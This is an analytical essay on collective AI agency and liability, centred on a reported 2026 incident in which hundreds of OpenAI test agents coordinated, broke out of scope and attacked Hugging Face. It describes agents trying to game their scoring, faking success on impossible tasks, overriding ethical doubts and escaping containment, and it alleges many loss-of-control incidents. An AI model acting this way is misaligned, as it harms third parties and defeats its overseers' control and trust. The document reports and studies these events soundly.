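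Tomas's case is also a problem for the reply, because he got his loan with the same vote totals as Ines on every condition. The bank may have a principled reason for treating the two applicants differently. All the doubts about Tomas came from one model, which might be too strict, whereas three models had doubts about Ines. But if the models are equally reliable and err independently, the two sets of votes are equally good evidence that the applicant meets the three conditions. The difference in treatment then comes only from how the bank counts the votes.

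For an applicant who wants to correct a mistake or improve the next application, the full record and a few reruns may well be enough. They also meet much of what the GDPR requires. Whether they justify the refusal depends on what the bank told its applicants. If it said that it lends to anyone whom three of the five models approve, it followed its rule. If it announced the three conditions, Ines can use the voting record to show that the bank's committee found she met them all.

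## A swarm of agents and a lawsuit: who answers when the group has no single reason

Ines knows whom to complain to, because the bank chose the five models and the rule that combined their votes. It is harder to say who is responsible for a group that nobody set up. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went beyond their instructions and took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

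OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, study the records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and aimed to make it look as if they had succeeded. This seems to be a single reason for what 700 agents did.

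### What the finding on motive rests on

An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked, and tagged every motive it found.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
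| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, so the average agent had nearly four motives. At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two motives, and the tags don't show which mattered more, so the model also picked a main motive for each agent. It chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. But Wijk and colleagues believe these two were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the classifications closely.

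The hundred agents were not a random sample of the 700 either. They joined when most of the agents around them were already joining the attack, so the agents that started it may have had other reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the tagging, also ran about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

Other evidence supports the general finding. On the day before the attack took off, most of the agents' messages to each other were already about ways to fool the scoring, so most of the agents quite likely wanted information about how to do this. It is less certain that they wanted it more than anything else.

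As with the chair's letters, a written reason may not be the one that caused the action. To find out, the investigators would have had to rerun the agents after convincing them that Hugging Face held nothing about the scoring. They could not do this because they had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers had none either. The attack faded after the search had turned up little of use, but many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, which could also explain the decline.

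### Seven hundred motives or one

Even if all 700 agents wanted to know about the scoring, their similar motives would amount to a group reason only if the group accepted it under a rule of its own, and this group had no settled rule for accepting anything. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about workers on strike. They coordinate and may share intentions, but the agency remains with the individual workers. An observer might still be able to predict the swarm's behavior by treating it as one agent in search of the scoring program, but as with the countries voting on pollution, that would not show that the swarm had accepted a reason.

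Some agents did act for the group, however. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and a few risked failing those tasks to get information for others. One wrote "We should obey collective", then asked for a delay, but agreed to go ahead after another agent reminded it of its promise.

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, takes such cases as evidence that the agents' shared conventions had become an authority over them. Some agents began using words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid getting in each other's way, and others copied these words. Agents that arrived later treated the conventions as reasons to act or to wait. Grinbaum calls the resulting order "the Board" and the process "self-transcendence", in which a group produces an order that then constrains its members as if it came from outside. On this account, the Board is less than a corporate agent because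 its membership kept changing and it had no unified procedure for making decisions.

In at least one small decision, the Board came close to having a reason. An agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher and request access to some data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. If the convention was that any agent could block a proposal, this one failed for a reason that the group's own rule supported. But the convention was unreliable. Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when no one objected. If each agent can decide how long the others have to object, it is unclear what counts as the group's consent.

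It is also unclear how much authority the Board had. Grinbaum relies on exchanges that the investigators selected with the help of AI, and leaves open how typical they are. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned helping others or the group, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. But more than 90% of the agents active at the height of the attack quickly joined it. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. However, going along with what others are doing is different from obeying a decision they have made together.

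### The wish for a ringleader

The easiest way to turn many motives into one is to find a leader. One agent that looks like a good candidate was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. It sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. But other coordinators had emerged, and agents often passed on parts of the assignments they received.

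Grinbaum compares the search for a leader with a story from the *Book of the Watchers*, an ancient Jewish text. Two hundred angels plan to come down to earth and take human wives. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. The oath turns his proposal into a joint undertaking for which they are all liable.

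The records of the July incident contain no such oath. Grinbaum calls it a "Hermon moment" when people retell a gradual process as if it had included an oath. Within days of the investigators' report, journalists were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Grinbaum accepts that people need such stories to make sense of records that nobody could read in full. The danger is that blaming a "rogue AI collective" draws scrutiny away from the people who designed and supervised the agents.

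### Responsibility gaps

Sometimes nobody may deserve all the blame. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but the law did not treat the company itself as responsible, and no individual's share of the blame seemed to match the harm.

List calls this a responsibility gap and adopts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when three things are true:

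- An entity that can act, but that nobody regards as responsible, does something.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

Autonomous AI could create gaps in responsibility even if its makers, owners and operators were all careful, because nobody can fully predict what it will do. List doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses these people. They can be responsible for a system's actions because they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. But List sees no guarantee that these shares will add up to the responsibility a human would have had for the same act.

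One way to close the gap is to hold the system itself responsible, as many philosophers would hold the ferry company responsible. This works only if the system is fit to be held responsible. Having no one else to blame is not enough, which is why nobody blames a hurricane. In List's view, an entity is fit if it can make moral judgments about its options and respond to them appropriately, has the information it needs to make those judgments, and has control over its choice. Some corporations meet these conditions through ethics committees and compliance departments. List sees no reason in principle why AI systems could not meet them too, though those that existed in 2021 did not.

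The agents in the July incident show how a system can meet part of the first condition. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. But most of those with doubts carried on, so they made the judgment but did not act on it. The group as a whole had no reliable way even to make such a judgment.

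List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility for what it does. Insurance or other assets would have to be available to compensate victims. Where responsible AI is unrealistic, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for the harm even if nobody can show they were at fault. Otherwise companies could hand risky decisions to machines and avoid blame by saying "the algorithm did it".

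### A reply to List

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply in the same journal, rejects both conditions. It argues that AI with moral judgment may never be feasible, and that people could die while waiting for it. Doctors make many mistakes, and a diagnostic system that made fewer would be worth having even without moral judgment. Regulators could monitor its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

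List could answer that a hospital may use such a system as long as somebody accepts liability for it. The reply argues that this is unfair, because a responsibility gap exists only where nobody is fully responsible. Strict liability would therefore make people pay in full for something that, by assumption, is not fully their fault. The author can think of only one plausible version, in which those who have agreed to answer for a company also answer for what its AI does. That would be ordinary corporate responsibility and would need no special principle for AI. If the aim is to compensate victims, a no-fault insurance scheme could pay them without holding anyone liable.

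The objection to the first condition is strong, but the objection to the second is weaker because making someone pay doesn't have to mean blaming them. It is fair to ask a company that profits from a risky activity to cover the damage, and the company will probably take more care if it has to pay. Insurance could have the same effect, but only if careless companies paid higher premiums. The reply also concedes that no-fault schemes may not be available in every field.

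Neither proposal fits the July incident very well. List is concerned with AI that operates in the open or makes high-stakes decisions, and sets aside systems whose effects stay within a restricted environment, such as an automated train in a tunnel. OpenAI's test was supposed to be contained in a similar way, so a regulator who believed the agents were isolated might not have applied List's conditions.

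It is also doubtful whether the incident left a responsibility gap. The agents could act, and a person who had broken into Hugging Face would have been responsible. The incident therefore meets the definition only if nobody else was fully responsible, which California disputes.

### Suing the company instead of the swarm

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later.

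The state relies on two laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it seeks court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, although it had publicly disclosed only 27.

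OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. As of early December 2026, there are no reports of a ruling, so the state's claims remain allegations.

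None of these claims requires the agents to have had a collective reason. If the investigators were wrong and most of the agents did want the answers, OpenAI would still have run the same models in the same environment with the same monitoring, and California could make the same case. The case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents might break out and attack someone. Knowing that such models sometimes take destructive or deceptive steps to complete a task, alone or together, is enough to foresee that.

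Motives still matter for preventing another incident. If impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat, OpenAI should remove those tasks, and if agents joined in because others had, it should work harder to keep them apart. A court can order better safeguards before anyone has worked out how much each factor contributed.

The suit raises a question about what OpenAI, rather than the swarm, believed as a group. The state alleges that the company *knew* its models were dangerous, and Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Suppose one team knew what the models could do and another knew that the test environment had holes, but nobody knew both. Asking whether the company knew that an escape was likely would then be much like asking whether a court has found a defendant liable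 when different majorities of judges accept each premise. Unlike the swarm, a company has officers and procedures that can settle what it is supposed to know, and a court can hold it to them.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

When a group of agents fails, engineers often look for the agent that caused the failure. *Who&When*, a standard set of test cases, contains records of failed tasks in which human experts have marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. The simplest method is to give one model the whole record and ask it to identify the responsible agent.

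*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has each agent review its own part in the failure and then vote privately on which components caused it. These can be people, software or equipment as well as agents. The researchers compared this method with a single model on 121 cases from *Who&When* and on two systems in which they had planted faults, one that plans therapy for children with walking difficulties and one that trades shares.

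Private voting was more accurate than voting after reading other agents' reviews in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of cases, by up to 50 percentage points. Agents who read each other's reviews before voting tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them also question each other did not restore the lost accuracy.

These results slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because it is given the number of faulty components in advance and names that many from the top of the count. In a real investigation nobody would know the number. The method also counts the accusations against each component separately, so its verdict can be one that no agent reached. Suppose the therapy system has two faults. The chief of rehabilitation accuses the doctor and a parent, the physiotherapist accuses the doctor and the patient, and the doctor accuses only the robotic walking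 platform. The doctor comes first with two votes. The platform comes second, because a vote that names fewer components gets slightly more weight. The method therefore names the doctor and the platform, although no agent accused both.

Even a correct verdict would identify the cause of the failure rather than the group's reason for acting. In one of the planted faults, the trading system's news analyst invents a corporate scandal. If the other agents believe it and the system sells its shares, the invention caused the mistake, but the system's reason for selling is that the company is in trouble. That is false, but the rationale could still be consistent, supported and operative.

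In other cases, no single component is at fault. If Ines really met all three of the bank's conditions, then three models each made one mistake, and the refusal depended on all three mistakes. The fault lies at least partly in the rule for counting the votes. A method like *POIROT* could detect this only if someone had listed the rule among the components to investigate.

The July incident would be harder still. The cases from *Who&When* involve at most four agents, and in each case the experts held one agent responsible. Among 1,200 agents, removing one might have changed very little. For example, two of them independently came up with the idea of personal mailboxes, several hours apart. An investigator could point to the first message on the main board, but another, less popular board already existed, and the agent that posted the message had asked for help with an impossible task without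 proposing an attack on anyone.
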